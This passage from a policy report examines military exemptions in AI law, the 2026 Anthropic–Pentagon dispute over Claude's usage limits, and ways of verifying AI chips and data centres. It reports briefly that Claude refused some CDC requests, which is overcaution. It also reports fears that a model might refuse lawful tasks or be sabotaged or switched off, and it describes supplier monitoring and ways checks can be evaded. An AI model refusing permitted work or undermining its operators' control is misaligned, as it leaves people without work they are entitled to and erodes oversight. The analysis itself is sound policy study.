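When the model goes back to the army, the army's use is exempt again, whether or not the army modifies the model. The Act does not require the company, the agency or the army to report the transfer. If the agency stopped using the system, the company would update the database to show that the system was no longer in service, but would not have to explain why. If the agency kept its copy and the army took another, the database would not change.

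The inspector could still consult the border version's technical documentation, which the company must keep for ten years after putting the system on the market. She could use it to find out what the system was trained on and how well it recognised people. She has no right to see the army's version, so she could not compare the two to see what had changed.

The crop model would be even harder to trace. Sorting fields is probably not a high-risk use, so the developer would not have to register the model even while only farmers used it. An army could then obtain it without any authority ever having had a record of it.

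### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has more members, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention requires governments to make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3 lets a state choose not to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, though the state must still conduct them in line with international law, including its human-rights obligations. The same article excludes matters of national defence altogether. The drafters had little choice about this, because the organisation's founding statute of 1949 excludes defence from its work in nearly the same words.

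Unlike the EU Act's exemption, the convention's defence clause doesn't include the word "exclusively", which makes it harder to apply to a model with two uses. The convention's explanatory report says that dual-use systems remain covered to the extent that their intended purposes are unrelated to national security. The border model would probably be treated the same way as under the EU Act. But the convention relies on governments to report on their own measures and set up domestic oversight. It has no product register and no list of documents that an inspector can demand, so an outsider would have even less chance of noticing that the model had changed hands.

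### Two tracks at the United Nations

The United Nations likewise separates its work on civilian AI from its work on military AI, a division that *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) calls a "clear separation". In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and limited both to non-military uses. The panel reports on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and the dialogue brings together governments, companies and researchers. The next dialogue is scheduled for 3 and 4 May 2027 (*S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue*, The Korea Times, 2026).

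The division is partly historical. In Goldberg's interview *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation traces the UN's debates on AI to 2013, when a human-rights investigator raised the question of autonomous weapons. The UN took up AI in general later, in other bodies. Leaving out military uses also made agreement easier. The Assembly adopted the terms of the panel and the dialogue without a vote, but its resolutions on military AI have divided the major powers.

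The UN General Assembly's main resolution on military AI is resolution 80/58, adopted on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored it. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024 but, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, objected this time that the text risked leading to global governance of the technology. The resolution did not restrict military AI, but it arranged three days of informal exchanges in Geneva and asked the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs to send a factual summary to the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament and security.

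Researchers, companies, campaigners and states from across the world took part in the exchanges from 15 to 17 June 2026. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) calls the United States the most notable absentee. China attended and supported a new UN process. Russia also attended, though it had voted against the resolution. It said it could accept a dialogue if every decision required consensus and all the big powers joined, and it proposed holding the dialogue in the UN Disarmament Commission, where any state can block a decision and American objections had already prevented formal meetings that year.

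In *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, Klare (2026) reports that participants discussed measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They agreed on none of these, though most wanted to keep talking. Just Security reports that many favoured an open-ended working group, a UN body that any member state can join, perhaps with a mandate limited to topics such as confidence-building measures. Such measures might one day include declarations about military AI, but the immediate dispute was over where to hold the talks.

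In the First Committee's debate that October, the United States said that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence" (PressAfrik, *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*). On 30 October the committee still adopted a third resolution from the Netherlands and South Korea, with 171 votes in favour, eight more than in the committee a year earlier. The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI (Nguyen, 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*). That sounds looser than a working group. The full Assembly holds the final vote on the committee's texts, usually in December. Talks on autonomous weapons continue separately, and in November governments extended them for two years.

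The UN Institute for Disarmament Research planned to launch a forum on military AI in October for governments, companies and researchers. According to ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026), the institute's director said that its new centre on AI and security had received money from all five major nuclear powers. The United States is therefore helping to pay for the institute's research on military AI while opposing UN negotiations on the subject.

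Excluding military uses no longer guarantees agreement on civilian AI. In November another Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by only 79 votes to 57, with more than 40 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports objections from the United States and the EU. The draft excludes military uses, according to *Зампостпреда при ООН* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Because the UN treats civilian and military AI as separate subjects, Russia can promote UN rules for civilian AI and vote against UN discussions of military AI without contradicting itself.

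### Reasons for the exemption and responsibility for the boundary

The simplest reason for the EU's exemption is that its member governments never gave it the power to regulate national security. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to each member state alone, and Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* cites this article as one justification for the exemption. This is a good reason for the EU not to inspect armies, but it does not prevent a member state from applying similar rules to its own armed forces.

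The recital also describes public international law as "the more appropriate legal framework" for military AI. This is right about attacks, because the law of armed conflict requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and a product-safety law has no way to do that. But international law has no counterpart to the Act's register, mandatory logs or routine inspections. States that review new weapons do so themselves, and they might not treat a model that only sorts surveillance pictures as a weapon.

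Secrecy is another obvious reason for the exemption. An army would not want a civilian authority to hold a list of its AI systems, or to learn from test results what those systems fail to recognise. The recital alludes to this by mentioning the operational needs of national security. Yet the Act already has procedures for protecting secrets. When a police or immigration authority develops its own high-risk system, the documents can stay on its premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may read them. Secrecy is therefore a reason to limit who inspects military systems and what they may disclose, but it supports a complete exemption only if governments trust no inspector.

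The main objection to these laws, that they leave nobody responsible for the boundary between civilian and military AI, is accurate for systems that move from civilian to military use. It is too strong for systems that move the other way, because the recital says who must make them comply. The Act protects people from harmful products, so the authorities' legal role ends when a civilian system becomes military, which is when someone checking a promise of peaceful use would begin to pay attention. The UN's separation has a similar gap. Its scientific panel covers non-military uses, and the military exchanges have no scientific body of their own, so neither has a clear mandate to study how civilian models become military ones.

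A modest remedy would require companies to notify the authority whenever a registered system goes to an exempt user. The authority could then keep a confidential count of these transfers without seeing what the army did next. Armies would probably still object, since a list of their purchases is useful intelligence. The rule would also miss unregistered systems, such as the crop model, and any model that an army downloads. At present, only the company that built the border model has a role at every stage, so what outsiders learn about the transfer depends largely on what the company asks its customers and chooses to disclose.

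## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, fought in public and in court over how the armed forces could use Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out two uses, while the department wanted no limits beyond those set by law. The lawsuits also showed how little a supplier may see or control once an army has its model.

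### From contract to blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, under looser terms than the commercial version. By January 2026 these terms allowed uses including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Despite both limits, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

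That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform, and the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat the company as a danger to national security and Claude as essential to it.

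On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the department. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any business with the company. Government lawyers later conceded that this order had no basis in statute. In early March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws. The risk memo behind the designation came from Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Two days after the date on his memo, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and said they were "very close".

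Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. Lin suspended the first in March and struck it down on 27 August. She held that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that nothing suggested the company would sabotage its models, the kind of danger the first law covers. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second designation in April, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions but thought the second law did not require a bad motive. The department may therefore remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it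 in defence work, while other agencies remain free to use it.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to it, since it had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The same day Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and that the department was not using Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). The department had kept using Claude during its bombing campaign in Iran, after the talks collapsed, according to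 a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Unless the full court intervenes, the dispute will enter December 2026 with one designation void, the other in force and no agreement on the two uses.

### Reliability and authority

Anthropic's best argument is that it knows Claude, having trained and tested it. A manufacturer that knows its product fails at a task has some responsibility not to sell it for that task, especially when failure could kill someone. Amodei accepts partly autonomous weapons and says that even fully autonomous ones may be critical to national defence, but he considers today's leading AI systems too unreliable to power them. He offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, and says it did not accept.

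Amodei's case against mass surveillance depends less on reliability, although Anthropic did worry that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. His main point is that the law is out of date. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He may well be right, but this is a political judgement, on which a software company has no special expertise. Reliability is a better argument for a supplier to make, though it justifies a limit only until the models are good enough.

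The department argues first that Congress, the courts and the president decide what the armed forces may do, and that voters can remove the politicians among them but not a company's chief executive. Amodei agrees that the military makes military decisions, and says his exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas" (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*). Somebody still has to decide whether a particular operation falls within such an area. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders proposed in December 2025 that the department call them in real time to request an exception. No commander would want to depend on that call during an attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any further role in operations.

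The military also needs dependable supply, even from an honest supplier. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of a product the military relies on. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem, but an army in combat might not have time to wait for a fix.

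These are good reasons to choose another supplier but much weaker reasons for a blacklist, because the department could have stopped buying Claude, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Government lawyers replied that ordinary procurement rules would not cover Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin answered that Michael's memo never mentioned this concern and that existing rules already seemed to cover it. The appeals court gave the department more latitude. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing financial harm to one company against judges managing how the department obtains AI during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

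The two sides disagreed less about the uses themselves than about who would interpret the limits on them. According to the radio station WFMD, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two limits would have restricted the department little. But if only the department could interpret them, its promise to observe them would be of little use to anyone else.

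### What the supplier can see

A supplier sees the most of how its model is used when it hosts the model, because every prompt and answer passes through its systems. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene, and Amodei says that Anthropic has shut down Chinese state-sponsored cyberattacks that tried to exploit the model. But the supplier still does not see what the customer does with the answers. If an army sent the crop model photographs of a road and asked it to count the tractors, the supplier could not tell whether the army was surveying traffic or looking for a convoy.

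Anthropic could see almost nothing on the department's networks. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, explained the arrangement in a declaration that the government did not rebut. Anthropic hands a finished model to the department or a main contractor, and cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. Lin therefore described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit".

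Anthropic had an interest in saying this, since the government had accused it of keeping a back door into its models. But the government then narrowed its claim, which makes Anthropic's account more credible. On 17 March Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from new versions, and government lawyers later said that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". The department was auditing the Anthropic software it already had, and it reported no malicious code.

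The appeals court focused on what Anthropic might build into the next version of Claude. According to Associated Press, the majority noted Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude", and thought the department could reasonably fear that a future model would refuse tasks the contract allowed. This is compatible with Lin's finding, because a supplier may have no control over a model after delivery and still have shaped its behaviour beforehand. The department tests each version and decides when to install it, so it would probably notice a blunt refusal, though not necessarily one that appeared only in rare circumstances. In its petition, Anthropic objects that the majority's reading of the law would presumptively cover every government contractor (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The objection seems fair for AI companies,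 since any developer could train unwanted behaviour into its next model.

A supplier has the least control when it gives a customer the weights to keep, as Meta found with ChatBIT. It has little more control over a model on a classified network, because it cannot access the model there either. The main difference is that a customer that holds the weights can also retrain and copy the model. The table summarises the three settings; the last row and some of the remedies are inferences from how models work.

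| Where the model runs | What the supplier can observe | What it can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's own cloud | Prompts, answers and accounts, but not what happens afterwards | Block requests, change the filters or close the account |
| The customer's classified network | Nothing directly; only what the customer or others report | Complain, sue, end the contract or withhold the next version |
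| Anywhere, after the customer receives the weights | Nothing, unless a paper, a leak or a captured copy reveals the use | Sue, if a court will hear the case, or withhold later versions |

On a classified network, the supplier would learn of a breach only from the press, a contractor or a whistleblower, or by asking, which proved risky for Anthropic. During one military operation, an Anthropic executive commented to one of the department's software suppliers about the use of Claude. The court record does not show whether the comment concerned law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job, and Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use. Michael still cited the comment in his memo as evidence of a "hostile posture". Other suppliers may conclude that it is safer not to ask.

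Enforceable limits conflict directly with dependable supply. If Anthropic had been able to read the prompts and switch Claude off remotely, it could have enforced its terms, but the department would have had good reason to call the company a risk. To defend itself in court, Anthropic had to show that it could not enforce its terms.

An independent auditor might ease this conflict. Claude Gov already records risk scores, so an auditor with a security clearance could read the high-scoring prompts and tell both sides only whether those prompts broke the contract. The auditor would have no power to interrupt an operation. However, the department would still control the machines that held the records, and the scores would miss anything Anthropic had not designed them to catch.

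### What a term forbids and what anyone can check

A contract can clearly forbid a use of AI without giving anyone a way to check compliance. Amodei defines fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate both selecting and engaging targets. On this definition, the ban would not cover a weapon that waited for a soldier to approve each target, even if the soldier barely considered the decision. An auditor would have to examine the software connecting Claude to the weapon to find out whether it needed approval, because the prompts might look the same either way.

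"Mass surveillance of Americans" is even harder to verify. A request to summarise one person's travel records could be part of an ordinary investigation, and becomes mass surveillance only when an agency does the same for very many people. An auditor would need to see the whole pattern of use, know which of the people were American, and have an agreed number at which surveillance becomes "mass". Even a supplier that could read every prompt might not know the people's nationalities.

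Outsiders can't always be sure what the terms say, either. In November Freedom Bunker quoted Michael complaining that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. The court record describes a much narrower dispute, over the two uses, and Amodei's February statement lists operational planning among the department's existing uses of Claude. Without the full contract, a reader can't tell whether Michael had other terms in mind or was exaggerating.

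Hegseth's January order shows that the department now asks every AI developer to accept an "any lawful use" clause. In February he told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the concerns it had. The clause limits use to what the law allows, so checking compliance means judging whether each use was legal. An inspector faces the same difficulty when "peaceful" means non-aggressive. Anthropic's two prohibitions instead describe kinds of activity, so an auditor with enough access could treat compliance largely as a question of fact.

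Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department. Lin's ruling describes an internal memo, published by the news site The Information, in which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed to. His opinion is weak evidence about how well the layer works, because OpenAI had just won the work his company was losing. In principle, though, technical limits have an advantage over Anthropic's contractual ones, because an auditor can test a filter by sending it forbidden requests and seeing whether it blocks them. The test is only useful if the department gives the auditor access and doesn't change the filter afterwards.

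### Whether a contract could reassure a rival

The checks so far concern a supplier and its own government. In *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, a paper for the think tank Centre for European Policy, Küsters and Conradie (2026) ask what a rival state could learn from limits on military AI. They argue that a commitment is credible only if the state making it has the ability and the incentive to keep it, and if the other side can check with enough confidence to adjust its own behaviour. Otherwise it is what game theorists call "cheap talk". If an army makes people review every target that AI recommends, it accepts delays, and a rival that can't see the reviews has no reason to accept the same delays.

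A short calculation shows why. Suppose a rival thinks there is a probability p that the other state is keeping its promise. It then sees some sign of compliance, which an honest state would show with probability a and a cheating state with probability b. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the state is honest becomes

pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a state is honest. If an honest state would publish a restrictive contract 90 per cent of the time and a cheat 80 per cent of the time, seeing the contract raises the rival's confidence only to about 53 per cent. If the state instead passes an audit that an honest state passes 90 per cent of the time and a cheat 20 per cent, confidence rises to about 82 per cent. These numbers are invented, but a cheat can easily imitate an honest state's contract because it gives up so little by publishing one.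 Küsters and Conradie call the extreme case, in which honest and cheating states look the same, a pooling equilibrium.

Küsters and Conradie suggest four ways for states to give each other better evidence. Developers could publish the results of standard tests of how their models behave in military crises. States could monitor the chips used to train advanced models. States could also report targeting errors caused by AI, much as the American and Soviet navies agreed in 1972 to notify each other of dangerous encounters at sea. Or they could build a standard set of constraints into military AI for an outside body to audit. Küsters and Conradie concede that states could stage the tests, hide their errors and disable the constraints after the audit. They also think that democracies should keep humans in control whatever their rivals do, because the law of armed conflict binds them anyway.

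They present the Anthropic dispute as an attempt to remove guardrails built into Claude's design. The later court record suggests that the two disputed limits were mainly contract terms. Those would give a rival even less to verify than refusals trained into a model, which an inspector could at least test.

China, for example, would have learned little about American restraint from Anthropic's original terms. China was not a party to the contract and could not sue if the department broke it. The limit on surveillance protected only Americans, and the terms expressly allowed offensive cyber operations. The limit on autonomous weapons applied only to Claude, so the department could have used another company's model in such weapons. The government also claimed the power to force Anthropic to drop both limits.

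Outsiders could learn more from the dispute than from the contract. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and it still refused, which is good evidence that the company meant what it said. But a rival also learned that the American government would not let a supplier set limits on lawful military use.

A contract could do more as part of a treaty. If two states agreed to keep certain models out of autonomous weapons, each could require its suppliers to write the ban into their contracts, keep records of use and report breaches to a joint inspectorate. The inspectors would then have evidence that didn't come from the government they were checking. But they would need to know that a supplier could report its own government without losing business, and the 2026 dispute gives them reason to doubt that.

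## Inspecting chips and data centres

Chips are easier to track than models, because nobody can copy them and thousands of them together need a large building and a lot of electricity. The American government already tries to check where exported AI chips go, because it wants to keep them from China and other rivals. Researchers have proposed more demanding checks that two rival states might accept from each other.

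### Location, user and end use

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes methods that the American government or exporters could introduce within about a year to verify an exporter's promises about where a chip will be (end location), who will control it (end user) and what they will do with it (end use).

The most direct way to verify a location is to visit it, but visits need a lot of staff, so Avellar would keep them for high-risk exports. A video tour is cheaper, though the customer could stage it or even generate the pictures with AI. Another method is to time how quickly the chip answers a message. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that modern AI chips can prove their identity cryptographically. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the authenticated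 reply. The delay limits how far away the chip can be:

d ≤ v × t / 2

Here d is the distance, t is the time for the round trip and v is the speed of the signal, about 200,000 km a second in optical fibre. If a server in Singapore gets its reply by cable after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds by cable, or 17 at the full speed of light. The customer can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it arrive early. A fast reply therefore shows that the chip is not in China, but a slow one may only mean that the network is busy.

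Researchers have demonstrated this method on Nvidia's H100 chips. It would fail if someone extracted the secret key that proves a chip's identity, because another machine near the server could then answer in its place. Avellar notes that it also shows little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, before they are switched on. This gap is serious because, Transformer reports, smuggling typically happens in transit, through shell companies that relabel the chips and then disappear.

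To verify the user, an exporter can search company filings for links between the buyer and organisations on the American government's restricted list. This may expose a front company before the sale, but it does not show who is using the chips a year later. To verify the use, Avellar suggests comparing the customer's stated plans for the chips with public records of its business. A farm-services company that ordered eight chips to analyse crop photographs would pass, and the check would not reveal whether it later sold the model it built for this to an army.

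### American law and practice in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, enforces American controls on dual-use exports. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), before November 2026 suppliers needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to companies headquartered in China and certain other states, wherever those companies operated. But a Chinese company could rent the same chips over the internet from a data centre in a third country.

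A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts such rentals. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give one of these companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is roughly its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, and the limit equals about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a figure of 750.

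At 40 per cent of their top speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to do 10²⁶ operations, the level at which President Biden's order had required developers to report. But they could train a model the size of the one behind ChatBIT from scratch in about three days, and the fine-tuning that produced ChatBIT would take them about 13 seconds. The limit may slow a Chinese company that wants to train a leading general model abroad, but it would not stop anyone from making a small military one.

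Whether a supplier needs a licence depends mainly on where the customer has its headquarters and how much computing it rents, although the government calls the rule an end-use control, so a Chinese hospital and a Chinese missile maker face the same limit. The clearest exception for a type of work is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shopping sites show people. A data centre that relies on this exception must file a notice with BIS. The rule also rescinded a Biden administration rule, never enforced, that would have controlled exports of some model weights.

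The new rule makes companies do much of the checking. BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how a foreign data centre screens its customers. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the doubt before going ahead and, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), is legally presumed to know of a prohibited use. A data centre also needs permission to start serving a restricted customer, even if its chips are already installed. This helps verification because it covers changes of use after the sale, but BIS still has to find out about them.

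BIS has a relatively small budget and outdated technology. Avellar writes that even the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027 would not fully make up the shortfall. Avellar suggests that accredited private auditors could do some of the work, but no accreditation system exists yet.

On 30 November, Nvidia announced that foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, must install its Fleet Intelligence monitoring software. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes it as an open-source program that runs on the customer's servers and sends readings to an Nvidia cloud service. On the newest chips, it can also confirm that the components are genuine and that nobody has altered their configuration. The software was originally voluntary. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where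 AI GPUs are running worldwide* that this made it a poor defence against smuggling, because operators could decline to use it. Nvidia also cannot use the software to switch off a chip.

The software covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia has not said what happens to customers that refuse.

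An accurate chip count may not settle a dispute. American and Singaporean authorities have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company linked to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases, for more than a year over suspected diversion of chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that Nvidia had "counted every one" of the chips Megaspeed deployed. Even if he is right, the count does not show who was using them remotely.

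Congress may soon make tracking compulsory. As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security Act would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. The current version would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or some way of monitoring inventories, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. By 4 December, the congressional leaders concerned had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but had not yet passed this one.

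Avellar suggests that export checks could be a trial for future international agreements on AI. This seems right about the technology, but the politics are different. A customer accepts Nvidia's software because it wants Nvidia's chips. China has its own chipmakers and is very unlikely to let an American company's cloud service collect readings from its military data centres.

### Checks between rival states

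Two rivals would need verification equipment that works even if they don't trust each other. The 2025 survey *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, describes six layers of verification. Some use security features inside chips, others use devices attached to them, and the rest rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. The survey cautions that many of the technologies still have to be built and tested against determined attempts to defeat them.

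*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a system that engineers could add quickly to existing data centres. The system would tap the network and repeat some of the computing work to confirm that the owner ran what it declared. The paper is a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The paper's stated aims include finding out where other researchers disagree, so the design is preliminary.

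To see how the various checks might fit together, imagine a state that declares a data centre with 100,000 chips. It gives the inspectors a list of serial numbers, and they compare the total with the manufacturers' records of sales. They then pick chips at random and ask each to prove its identity. If a share f of the declared chips is missing or different from what the list says, the chance that n random checks find at least one is

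1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 1 per cent, meaning that the owner has misdeclared 1,000 of the 100,000 chips, about 300 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. For the same f, the size of the data centre makes very little difference, so about 300 checks would also be enough for a million chips. If the owner has misdeclared only 100 chips, inspectors need about 3,000 checks, and for 10 chips they need about 26,000. These figures assume that a check always detects a misdeclared chip. If such a chip passes half the time, inspectors need about 600 checks instead of 300.

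A missing chip does not prove cheating, because an honest owner may have sent it away for repair. If 1 per cent of an owner's chips are away, inspectors will find about three missing in a sample of 300. They would need repair records and an agreed margin for ordinary losses, and a cheat would try to keep the number of missing chips within that margin. Sampling also cannot detect chips in a building that the state never declared, or show what the chips that are present are used for.

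Monitoring the power supply could help inspectors estimate how much of a data centre is running. An H100 uses up to about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Network traffic gives more information about the type of work. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange updates in a regular rhythm, while chips that answer users' questions mostly work in small groups. Inspectors who recorded this traffic might notice a large training run that the owner had described as customer service. They probably wouldn't notice a small job, because 1,000 of the 100,000 chips would use only about 1 per cent of the power.

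An inspector would want the owner's logs, with some assurance that nobody had rewritten them. The owner can give each entry a short digital fingerprint, computed from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint, and deposit the latest fingerprint with the inspectors every hour. If anyone later changes an entry made before a deposit, the recomputed fingerprints will no longer match the deposited one. This makes the log tamper-evident, but the owner could still have written a false entry in the first place.

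Inspectors can catch false entries by recomputing part of a training run. During training, the owner regularly saves the weights and deposits a fingerprint of each copy, along with fingerprints of the data and program. Afterwards, the inspector picks a short stretch of the run. Trusted machines start from the saved weights, repeat the stretch and compare the result with the next saved copy. The comparison has to allow for small rounding differences, because chips working in parallel do not always add numbers in the same order.

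Cankaya proposes that the owner and the inspector each supply computers they trust, cross-check the results, and share them under controls that protect confidential information. If the owner supplied all the machines, it could program them to approve anything, and if the inspector did, the machines might send the owner's model weights to the inspector.

If the owner divides a training run into 100,000 stretches, repeating 300 of them takes only 0.3 per cent of the original computing, which is little enough to be practical. The odds of detection are the same as for the chips, and the method would work best against large deceptions. A concealed job the relative size of the ChatBIT fine-tuning, about 1/20,000 of the run, would fill five stretches, and 300 random checks would have about a 1.5 per cent chance of hitting any of them.

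The table separates what already exists from what is still a proposal.

| Method | What it could show | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing a chip's reply | That a chip is within a certain distance | Demonstrated on H100s; Nvidia sells software that uses similar measurements |
| Customer checks | Who buys or rents the chips | Part of American export law |
| Random checks against an inventory | That declared chips are present | Chips can prove their identity, but no rival states run such checks |
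| Power and network monitoring | The scale and rough type of the work | Operators do it for themselves; sharing the data with a rival is a proposal |
| Tamper-evident records | That nobody has altered the log | The mathematics is standard; a version that rivals would trust is a proposal |
| Network taps with recomputation | That the work matches the declaration | A working paper |
| On-site visits | Which equipment is in the building | Sellers visit customers; rivals do not visit each other |

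Inspectors would still have to visit to install the taps, look for unlisted cables and confirm that the building matches its plans. The other methods would mainly reduce how often they had to come back.

### Whether a record of computation shows its purpose

Suppose these methods gave an inspector a complete, honest record of everything a data centre had computed. She could learn almost nothing from the amount of computing about whether the work was military, since an army's payroll and its targeting software can use the same number of chips for the same number of hours. If she could also read the program, she could tell an image model from a language model. She could learn more from the training data. Recomputation makes it possible to search the data for suspicious material, such as labelled pictures of tanks, because the trusted machines must load the real data to repeat the work. The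 two states could agree to have those machines search for items on a fixed list and report only whether they found any.

Such a search would go beyond Cankaya's system, which would confirm declarations. Like a ban on military training data, the search would miss the crop model and catch mine-clearing charities. The greater difficulty is that people often decide what a model is for after the computing has finished. If a company trains a model in March and an army copies it in June, the March record is accurate and contains nothing military. Inspectors can therefore use a record of computation to challenge a claim of peaceful use, but can rarely use it to confirm one.

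This is less of a problem for agreements that don't depend on purpose. If two states agreed to tell each other before any very large training run, inspectors would need to know only how much computing took place and when. Most of the proposed methods suit this kind of agreement.

### Monitoring only military computing

Fujimoto and Benz try to connect computing with its purpose by monitoring only the computing used to develop military AI. They propose equipment that would track it across the participating countries, much as earlier projects monitored nuclear sites, and they think this could eventually make limits on military computing enforceable. They accept that limits on computing for general models are contentious because they could harm innovation, privacy and economic competition. A system restricted to armed forces would avoid much of that argument.

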